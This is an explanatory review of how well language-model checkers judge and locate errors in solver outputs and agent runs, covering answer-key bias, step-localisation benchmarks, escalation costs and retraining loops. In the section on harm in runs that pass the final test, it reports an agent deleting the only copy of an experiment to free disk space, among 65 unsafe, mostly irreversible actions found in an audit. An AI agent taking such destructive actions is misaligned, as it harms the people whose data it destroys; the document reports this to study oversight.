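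They first took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the answer key. Checkers flagged these solutions less often than with the true key, by 65.9 percentage points, and less often than with no key, by 38.9 points, so the false key misled them. In 177 cases, a checker without a key had correctly identified the faulty step. The same checker passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true key, but in 98 when given the false one.

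The second swap used 50 sound solutions. The false key was a wrong answer that another solver had given to the same question. It raised flagging by 58.0 points, and in 83% of the new flags, the checker blamed a step in the working rather than the final answer. For example, a checker told that the shop needs 7 bags might find fault with the correct step 60 − 24 = 36.

The table lists the checkers from weakest to strongest. Changes are in percentage points.

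| Checker | Balanced accuracy, no key | False key matches wrong answer, compared with true key | False key matches wrong answer, compared with no key | False key contradicts sound solution, compared with true key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
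| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

A false answer key misled even the strong models. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions without a key, but only 19.2% when given a false key that matched the wrong answer. Gemini's rates were 84.1% and 26.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate changed least because it flags nearly everything, including 92% of sound solutions. Fable 5 ran out of output budget on 12 of the 50 sound solutions, but excluding the model hardly changes the averages.

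Some of this trust in the key is reasonable. In this set, 55% of all solutions are sound, compared with 84% of those with right answers, so a match with a reliable key is good evidence that the working is sound. Passing a false step that the same checker can find on its own is harder to defend, and so is reporting a fault in a sound step. Keys are also sometimes wrong, as they were for 16 of the 99 questions. A solver that reproduces a faulty official answer would benefit from the same leniency, even if no one had tampered with the test.

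Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, they had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The models' average mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks with no reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one and 31.6% with a corrupted one. The models were told to mark strictly against the supplied solution, so part of the extra error came from following instructions. The checkers in the swap experiment were told to look for false steps and not merely compare answers, but they still followed the answer key.

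Models don't always defer to a reference answer, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with an unrelated wrong answer. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in applying the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the false reference but contradicted what it knew. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem nearly disappeared when the false reference agreed with the model's own belief. A reference answer probably has the most influence when the checker has no firm answer of its own, which is often the case on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

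### How much can 24 solutions show?

The finding about right answers with flawed reasoning rests on 24 solutions, and the error undermined the argument in only two of them. Part of one question asked whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The solver correctly answered "down", but gave the reason that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

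The other 22 errors didn't affect the answer. Eight were in exploratory passages or were later repaired by the solver, seven were side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra, such as a wrong factor that appeared twice and cancelled out. The checkers caught the two serious errors 87.5% of the time without a key and 56.2% with a trusted one, but two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion. Also, none of the solvers was trying to deceive its checker.

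The labels are uncertain. The physicists and the two-model debate both labelled 174 solutions. They agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. The people and models that set the labels knew the correct answer, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached it. If so, the true number of flawed solutions with a correct answer is higher than 24.

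Uncertain labels also lower the localisation scores. On 19 flawed solutions where the physicists, the debate and the final label all picked the same step, the checkers named that step 38.2% of the time without an answer key and 63.2% with a trusted one. These were probably the clearest errors, so the figures likely overstate how well the checkers locate errors in the full set. The first swap depends much less on the step labels, because it mainly requires knowing that the final answer is wrong.

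The panel's averages are a poor guide to any particular checker. Without a key, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of sound ones. Its balanced accuracy of 0.844 is above the panel's average with a trusted key, so switching from an average checker to Fable 5 improved accuracy more than giving the average checker the answer. For a cascade that already uses a strong model, the results for Fable 5 and Gemini are more relevant than the mean.

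### Do other studies find the same?

Nobody appears to have repeated the physics experiment. The closest independent evidence is from maths. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) put flaws into correct solutions without changing the final answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions without an answer key.

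All nine models did well when the reasoning and the answer were both right (at least 90.5% judged correctly) or both wrong (at least 97.4%). When flawed reasoning led to a right answer, OpenAI's o1 judged 25.2% of solutions correctly, GPT-5 51.6%, and Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. On a set of grade-school problems, 195 people recruited online judged 74.5% of such solutions correctly. Some of the planted flaws are debatable, because a deleted step would often not count as an error under Yeadon's rules.

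In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. A checker in a cascade can do the same, and if it makes the same mistake as the solver, that mistake acts like the false key in the first swap.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer caused the leniency. They replaced the final answer with a wrong one in flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. But the new answer doesn't follow from the working, so a careful checker should reject the altered solution for that reason alone. The physics swap avoids this problem because it leaves the solution as the solver wrote it.

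Having the reference answer doesn't guarantee a good verdict, either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of three OpenAI models some code and the reference answer, and had them judge a solver's analysis of the code's security as correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the panel's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted a claim that null characters inside a text would make it overflow its allotted memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character, so the overflow can't happen that way.

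In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had a checker decide whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. The checker was right on a small set of cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answers. A good score therefore didn't require reading the reasoning, as with the 0.888 in the physics study.

### Does it help to hide the ending?

If a plausible final answer makes a checker lenient, one remedy is to have it judge each step before it is shown the rest of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues tried this by making a separate model call for each step. Each call included the problem and the solution up to that step, but no answer key, and the checker decided whether that step introduced the first error. They flagged the whole solution if the checker objected to any step.

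| | Whole solution in one call | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First wrong step named exactly | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Share of flawed solutions missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |

Hiding the ending didn't help. Balanced accuracy differed only slightly, and the score with the ending hidden, 0.614, is within the 95% interval for reading the whole solution (0.605 to 0.666). The drop in localisation seems more likely to be real, since 0.196 is below the interval for reading the whole solution (0.212 to 0.312).

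This comparison changes three things. The checker can't see later steps, it receives the solution in pieces, and it makes many decisions instead of one. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the results can't separate these effects. False alarms can build up over many decisions, but the averages suggest that this was not the main cause here. On average, the step-by-step checkers missed 42.2% of flawed solutions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.614, which implies that they passed about 65% of sound ones, almost the same as in the single-call condition. Fable 5 passed 96.7% of sound solutions one step at a time and 96.1% when it read them whole. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash raised fewer false alarms step by step, on 82% of sound solutions instead of 92%.

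Most of the loss in balanced accuracy therefore came from missed errors. A strange result in step 9 can reveal a mistake in step 3, but a checker that sees only the first three steps doesn't have that clue. The prompt also told the checker to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps, so it was unlikely to re-examine an error it had missed.

The experiment also doesn't compare a step-by-step check with a pass or fail verdict, because the checkers that read the whole solution also had to find the first wrong step. Ling's step-by-step loop also works on the full response, so it is closer to that condition than to one call per step. The lower scores are evidence against checking a solution piece by piece while it is incomplete, but they don't show whether labelling the steps of a finished solution helps.

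One way to isolate the effect of the final answer is to give the checker the whole solution in one call with only that answer removed. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, did this with statistical detectors, which mostly estimate whether an answer is wrong by comparing several responses to the same question. Many of the detectors' results changed considerably, although the working was the same. A model that reads the argument might react differently, and deleting the answer may not hide it. The pens solution would still end with 34 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.67, which a checker can round up to get the answer.

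## How accurately can strong models find the first wrong step?

Noticing that a solution is wrong is easier than finding its first wrong step. On the physics questions in the previous section, checkers without an answer key found the exact step in about a quarter of flawed solutions. In other tests, the share ranges from less than 5% to more than 80%, depending on the checker, the difficulty of the problem and the length of the solution.

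### ProcessBench

Most later tests follow the format of ProcessBench (2024). The checker receives a maths problem and a solution divided into steps. It returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions that get −1 and the share of flawed solutions for which the checker names exactly the right step. A checker that gets 95% of the error-free solutions and 60% of the flawed ones right scores 73.5.

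The problems range from grade-school to olympiad level. Pandit and colleagues classify only about 10% as open-ended. The rest have a single final answer, which a checker may have memorized during training or may be able to derive.

Scores on ProcessBench are now fairly high. Llama 3.3 70B scores 58.0, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3. In the OPV tests described earlier, the best open models gave exactly the right response for about 85% of solutions. *Reasoning Jury*, from August 2026, excludes ProcessBench because its solutions are much shorter than those in newer tests.

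### Olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, is a much harder set. Its 80 questions come from ten recent olympiads, and 78.5% of its 200 solutions answer open-ended questions, so remembering an answer helps little. Three leading models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps.

GPT-5 did best of the 29 checkers in the study. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7% on judging whether a whole solution was correct and 70.6% on naming the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, but its Balanced F1 on naming the first error in the study was only 37.3, compared with 69.7 for GPT-5.

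Balanced accuracy makes weak checkers look better than they are on this task, because a checker that passes every solution scores 50% without locating an error. Counts are easier to interpret. The published percentages imply that 42 solutions were sound and 158 were flawed, and give the following counts for checkers that labelled every step.

| Checker | Sound solutions passed (of 42) | Flawed solutions flagged (of 158) | First wrong step named exactly (of 158) |
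|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 111 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

GPT-5 flagged 94% of the flawed solutions, but in more than a quarter of those, the first step it flagged was not the first incorrect one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share was 43%. The flag's location matters if the stronger model keeps the steps before it.

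Gemini scored ten points higher when it labelled every step than when it was asked directly for the first error, entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. It passed 34 sound solutions when labelling steps, compared with 22 when asked directly. It located slightly fewer errors, 81 compared with 83.

### Why weak checkers pass almost everything

The weaker checkers in the table rarely raise false alarms because they rarely report an error. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern in the labels for individual steps. The share of wrong steps caught falls almost to zero from the strongest checker to the weakest, while the share of correct steps passed rises almost to 100%.

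This ranking roughly matches how well the models solve very hard problems themselves, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker needs some ability to solve such problems before it can check them. That makes sense because a false step in a fluent proof reads much like a true one. The checker needs a reason to reject it, such as a counterexample or a missing case, and a model that can't find one tends to accept the step.

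In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof by cases for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. It split a number into a whole part and a remainder, but left out the case where the whole part is even and the remainder is less than a third. Experts marked the step incorrect, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it.

Weak checkers can also be too strict. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest checker in the physics study, flagged 92% of sound solutions. A weak checker's verdict depends little on whether the work is sound. Depending on the model and the task, it may pass most solutions or flag most of them.

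### More compute, and models checking themselves

Letting a checker reason for longer helped. On labelling steps, gpt-oss-120b's Balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The smaller gpt-oss-20b rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5 improved by about 12%.

Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20b hardly changed the score. They argue that a checker has to work through the steps in order, so spending more time on each step helps more than collecting many hurried judgements. A vote also can't catch an error that most of the quick checks miss.

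*Reasoning Jury* combines several checks and can keep a defect that only one of them found. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b each list the defects they find, and then either another call verifies and merges the lists or the copies debate them. On Hard2Verify's step labels, this scored up to 12 points higher in Balanced F1 than single checks by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The merging version cost 8% as much as Opus 4.6, and the debate version cost 16% as much.

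Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models'. This may be favouritism, or Gemini's mistakes may be harder to see, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. This is encouraging for cascades, where the solver is weaker than the checker.

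For most problems, each model was more accurate at labelling its own steps as right or wrong than at writing them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker need not be as powerful as the best solvers. But a checker that marked every step as correct would be accurate exactly as often as the solver, so beating the solver's accuracy is a low bar.

### Long runs by AI agents

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same task to runs by AI agents. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps, from software repair, terminal use and biological data analysis. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response.

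People marked the first mistake in each flawed run. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still complete the task.

The table shows results for four of the six checkers. The last column is worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Type of run | First mistake named exactly | Named within three steps | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs flagged |
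|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Software | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 32.3% | 53.5% | 97.8% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Computer use | 32.2% | 54.2% | 93.4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer use | 29.9% | 53.2% | 97.0% | 70% |
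| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.6% | 41.9% | 92.2% | 51% |

Every checker named the exact first wrong step in less than a third of these flawed runs, though the best came within three steps about half the time. On the flawed biology runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 63.2% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since flawed biology runs average 12 steps, compared with 28 for software and 35 for computer use. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and there were only 38 flawed biology runs.

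Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a flawed run is far easier than locating the mistake. The best F1 for detection was 69.9 on software and 88.2 on computer use. But these scores are only slightly higher than the 67.5 and 85.7 that a checker would get by flagging every run, because flawed runs make up 51% of the software set and 75% of the computer-use set.

The checkers also made different kinds of mistakes. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the sound runs, while Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. On computer-use tasks, however, Opus flagged half of the sound runs. A model's errors on one kind of task don't reliably predict its errors on another, so anyone using a checker needs to measure both false alarms and missed errors on their own tasks.

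### Harm in runs that pass the final test

A run can complete its task and still do damage. In one run that the final test scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Rahman and colleagues had language models audit all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions. The main judge found 65, none of which was necessary for the task, and 75% of which were irreversible. Two judges' estimates of how many runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14. Such runs are rare, but checking only the outcome would miss all of them.

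Labelling steps doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the benchmark, 54% of the unsafe actions are labelled as correct steps, probably because a mistake is defined by its effect on progress toward the task. If the task is to free up disk space, for example, deleting someone's data can count as progress. A perfect checker following that definition would pass these actions, so a check for harm needs its own instructions.

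### Scout, a small trained checker

Rahman and colleagues also trained a checker called Scout, which has only four billion parameters. They showed Gemini 3 Flash the correct step labels for agent runs and had it write reasoning to support each label. They trained Scout to imitate this reasoning, then trained it further by having it write four analyses of each run and rewarding labels that matched the correct ones.

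The reward was hard to design because most steps are correct, even in flawed runs. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the checker passes, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it flags. The table compares two possible rewards for a run with 18 correct steps and two wrong ones.

| What the checker does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
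| Flags every step | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Flags one wrong step and nine correct ones | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flags one wrong step and three correct ones | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Flags both wrong steps and three correct ones | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With the average, a checker scores 0.50 by passing every step. A model that has just begun to find errors, as in the third row, scores no higher, so training can easily leave it passing everything. The product is zero for a checker that passes everything or flags everything, and it rewards even a weak ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones. Rewarding only a perfect set of labels would also fail, because even an accurate checker would rarely get the reward. A checker that labels 95% of steps correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and all the steps of a 100-step run less than 1% of the time.

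The product is zero whenever the checker finds none of the errors, and if all four analyses of a run score zero, the model has nothing to learn from. The product therefore makes up only 70% of the reward on flawed runs, and the other 30% is for a correct verdict on the run as a whole. On a run with no errors, the checker gets the 70% only if it marks every step as correct.

This reward weights the first wrong step the same as any later one. In a run with eight wrong steps, a checker that misses the first but flags the other seven, with no false alarms, still scores 0.875 on the product. Flawed computer-use runs in the training data average 7.5 wrong steps, so such runs are common.

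Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, and that it could still locate them in biology runs, which were not in its training data. They give more detail about using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at a task. On 89 terminal tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, a difference of about five tasks. On 500 software tasks, the figures were 78.0% for Scout, 75.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Scout makes these choices by giving each run a single probability of being correct, so the results are evidence that a small trained model can judge whole answers well, but little evidence of how well it locates errors.

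### The visible error and the original one

A mistake often leads to more mistakes, and a later one may be easier to see. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. A checker that misses the first mistake may therefore have several later ones to find, and if it finds one of those, it will report the wrong step as the first mistake.

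Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, give the example of a medical question about what damages the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 are reasonable statements about genes and the immune system. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious error because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. A method that judged each step only against the earlier ones flagged step 5 and missed the original error in step 2.

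The paper's own method, PRO, checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the next step. If a step follows from what came before but doesn't support the next one, PRO splits that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. After finding a problem, it lists up to five steps where the error may have begun, rewrites each, and tests whether the new version fits with the steps around it. A final model call picks the most likely source of the error.

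The second question is useful for imperfect checkers, which may notice a mistake only through its consequences. A perfect checker would not need it, because it would reject every false step immediately. The table compares PRO with a single reading of the whole solution on the school-maths part of ProcessBench and on 450 medical traces, half of which had an inserted error.

| Checker and test | Errors located, one reading | Errors located, PRO | Sound traces passed, one reading | Sound traces passed, PRO |
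|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 65.7% | 76.8% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, maths | 80.7% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, medical | 27.1% | 38.2% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, medical | 44.9% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 48.9% |

With PRO, Qwen located more errors but also raised more false alarms. DeepSeek, which was already better at locating errors, gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Looking for the source of an error therefore seems to help most when the checker is weak. It may also help more when the reasoning is long. On the shortest artificial addition problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly lower with PRO than with a method that only looks backwards (98.4 against 99.4), but on the longest it scored much higher with PRO (56.5 against 46.6).

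Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, measured how late the flags come in 102 failed coding-agent runs, which averaged 52 steps each. They looked for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step that, if replaced, could have let the run succeed. Their system, also called TrajAudit, uses the test that the agent's code failed to guess which phase of the work caused the failure. It then reads the run with most of the tool output hidden, and opens hidden parts as needed.

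With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the checker, TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 24.5% for reading the whole run once and 22.6% for reading one step at a time. The step-by-step method also used more than twice as many tokens as TrajAudit. Much of TrajAudit's success depended on the failed test, which informed its initial guess. Without that guess, its accuracy fell to 34.3%. In a cascade, the solver's answer usually hasn't been tested, so the checker has no such clue.

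When TrajAudit picked the wrong step, 81% of its choices came after the true one, by an average of 14.5 steps. Errors in the first fifth of a run were the hardest to locate, with accuracy of 19–26% depending on the model, compared with 54–57% for errors near the middle. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start may work consistently from then on, so the run doesn't visibly change from good work to bad. TrajAudit often flagged the later step where the mistaken plan first appeared in the code. On a long run, a flag is therefore stronger evidence that the error began by that step than that it began exactly there.

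### How far do people agree?

The reliability of the human labels limits a checker's score. Both agent studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For TRAVERSE, kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake was. For the *TrajAudit* runs, it was 0.78 on the location of the first mistake. Chance matches are rare with dozens of steps to choose from, so two people picked the same step roughly four times in five. Agreement was lower in the physics study, where the two sets of labels named the same step 51% of the time.

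The figures for agents come from runs that suit this kind of labelling. Wang, Xie and Huo kept only 102 of 500 candidate runs, after removing those with unclear instructions, unfair tests or more than one failed test. Rahman and colleagues discarded runs when a third person could not settle a disagreement about the label. They also found that 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually. In ordinary use, there will often be no clear first wrong step.

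Human disagreement can't explain the low scores on agent runs, since the best checkers matched the labels less than a third of the time. It matters more for ProcessBench, where the best scores are around 85% and some of the remaining errors may come from debatable labels. The biology labels in TRAVERSE may be biased towards the answers models tend to give, because the people marking them could see a language model's suggestions, although they were told to check each step independently.

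There is some direct evidence that the labels mark real causes of failure. In 30 of the TrajAudit runs, the annotators replaced the step they had marked with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. Fixing the marked step was therefore enough in these runs, but fixing an earlier step might also have worked.

### Results with newer models

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are the strongest checkers in the TRAVERSE results. More capable models have come out since, but newer versions don't always score higher. When *Reasoning Jury* repeated Hard2Verify's step-labelling test with the original prompt, GPT-5.4 got a Balanced F1 of 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8.

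GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 with the jury's own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in the original study. The change of prompt is a likely reason for the gap. Under Hard2Verify's strict rule, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and a checker listing specific defects may leave such steps out.

In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, failed solutions by two smaller models and asked it to quote every error that the solver had not corrected. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and Astra was not given the correct answers. It marked 3,197 errors, about 4.5 per failed solution. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed a random sample of 48 and confirmed 42 (87.5%). With a sample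 this small, the confirmation rate for all 3,197 could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 94%.

This measures only Astra's precision. Li and colleagues did not count the errors that Astra missed or check whether the earliest error it marked was the first one in the solution. Astra was also told that every solution had failed, and a checker in a cascade does not have this information. Its reviewer came from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes.

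## When should a doubtful answer be escalated?

Escalation makes sense when the stronger model is more likely to be right by a large enough margin to justify its price. Suppose the solver's answer is right with probability p, the stronger model would be right with probability r, a right answer is worth v dollars more than a wrong one, and an answer from the stronger model costs L dollars. Escalation then pays if

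(r − p) × v > L

In the cascade by Ling and colleagues, Gemini's answer to a GSM8K question cost about 1.8 cents. If Gemini is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer does $1 of harm, the system should escalate any answer whose probability of being right, p, is below about 0.93. If a wrong answer does only five cents of harm, the threshold falls to 0.59. Nobody knows p, so the system has to estimate it, mainly from the checker's report.

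### The two mistakes

A cascade can accept a wrong answer or escalate a right one. A wrong answer that it accepts goes straight to the user. Escalating a right answer wastes the price of the stronger model's answer, and occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Rajput and colleagues write the error rate that users experience as a sum:

wrong answers delivered = solver's error rate × missed-error rate + the stronger model's wrong answers to escalated questions

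In the cost model's example, the solver gets 15 of 100 questions wrong. The checker escalates 10.5 of those wrong answers, along with about 4.3 right ones, and accepts the other 4.5 wrong answers. If the stronger model fails on 20% of the escalated questions the solver got wrong and 2% of those the solver got right, it adds 2.2 wrong answers, bringing the total to 6.7. If the checker missed 15% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the total would fall to 4.9. Even a perfect checker would leave three wrong answers, because the stronger model can't solve those questions either.

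### How false alarms build up

In a step-by-step check, one flagged step is enough to escalate the whole question. If the checker wrongly flags each correct step with probability a, and these mistakes are independent, it escalates a sound n-step solution with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
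| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |

Treating false alarms on different steps as independent is a strong assumption. A checker that wrongly flags a solver's notation may flag it in every step, so its false alarms will cluster in a few solutions. If they clustered completely, a 2% rate per step would also be a 2% rate per solution, whatever the length. Real checkers probably fall between independence and complete clustering. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, checking one step at a time raised hardly any more false alarms than reading the whole solution. Because clustering can vary, it makes sense for anyone running a cascade to measure the false-alarm rate per solution, separately for short and long solutions.

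The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence before flagging a step. To flag fewer than 5% of sound 30-step solutions, a checker has to wrongly flag fewer than 0.17% of sound steps, again assuming that false alarms are independent across steps. But this stricter standard will also let more real errors through.

Checking the flagged step a second time is more selective. Suppose the second check upholds 20% of the false alarms and 90% of the justified flags. The false-alarm rate then falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and from 45% to 11% for a 30-step solution, but a tenth of the errors caught by the first check are lost. The added work is small, because a sound 30-step solution needs only about 0.6 extra checks on average.

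Voting works well only if the checks fail independently and each catches most errors. If three independent checks each have a 2% false-alarm rate, a majority vote wrongly flags a correct step 0.12% of the time. But if each check catches a given error only 40% of the time, the majority catches it 35% of the time, so voting misses more errors than a single check does.

### Better solvers make errors that are harder to catch

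Rajput and colleagues measured how often whole-answer checks missed errors made by Qwen2.5 solvers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as checker on GSM8K, the missed-error rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest solver to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter solver. Differences among the three largest solvers were within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the rise to more capable solvers making subtler mistakes, since obvious mistakes disappear first.

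More wrong answers apparently reached users from the 14-billion-parameter solver than from the smallest one. Although the larger solver made fewer mistakes, the checker missed a much higher share of them. The paper's error margins imply that the smallest solver got roughly 180 of 300 questions wrong and the larger one roughly 75. The checker would then have accepted about 22 wrong answers from the smallest solver and 41 from the larger one.

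There is reason to doubt this result. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters got 14.7% of GSM8K wrong, so an error rate of 25% is suspiciously high for a model almost five times as large. The program that compared answers with the key may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. If so, the checker was right to accept them, and part of the rise to 0.55 comes from scoring errors.

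On harder maths problems with a seven-billion-parameter solver, gpt-4o-mini missed 42% of errors as the checker, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and gpt-5-mini missed between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of questions when 39% of the answers were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that buying a better checker cancels the saving the cascade was meant to provide.

Out of 100 questions, GPT-4.1 caught about 37 of the 39 wrong answers and raised about nine false alarms. A perfect checker would still have escalated 39 questions, so most escalations come from giving a small solver problems that are too hard for it. In exchange for the false alarms, GPT-4.1 accepted only about two wrong answers, compared with about 16 for gpt-4o-mini. All these checkers date from 2024 and 2025, and each rate on the hard problems is based on only about 78 wrong answers.

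### Errors that don't show up in the system's own figures

Without an answer key, an operator has to judge a cascade by figures from the checker, such as the share of delivered answers it rejects on a second reading. That share is bound to be low because the checker has already accepted most of those answers. In the test by Rajput and colleagues, it stayed near 3% while the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

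The true rate rose because the researchers were retraining the solver as they went. When an answer was rejected, they took the question the solver had apparently failed, paired it with a better model's answer, and used the pair for fine-tuning. They tried this on two solvers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using corrections from OpenAI models and from a larger Qwen model. Every attempt made the solver worse. After repeated rounds, its error rate reached 100% because it stopped writing answers in the required format.

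They blame the choice of examples, which were the hardest questions answered in another model's style. They tried only a simple recipe, and a mixture that included ordinary questions might have done better. Each training result comes from a single run, so the exact path from 14% to 32% could differ in a repeat. The gap between the true error rate and the checker's figure is better established, since even a solver they didn't retrain had a delivered error rate of about 13%, four times the checker's figure.

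Even successful retraining would tend to leave in place the errors that the checker accepts, because the checker never sends them for correction. Rajput and colleagues simulated a case where retraining does help. The error rate among delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the rate measured by the checker stayed below 5%. Using four checkers with different weaknesses, and rejecting an answer if any of them objected, lowered the final error rate to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth, and training on the mistakes found, lowered it only to 22%.

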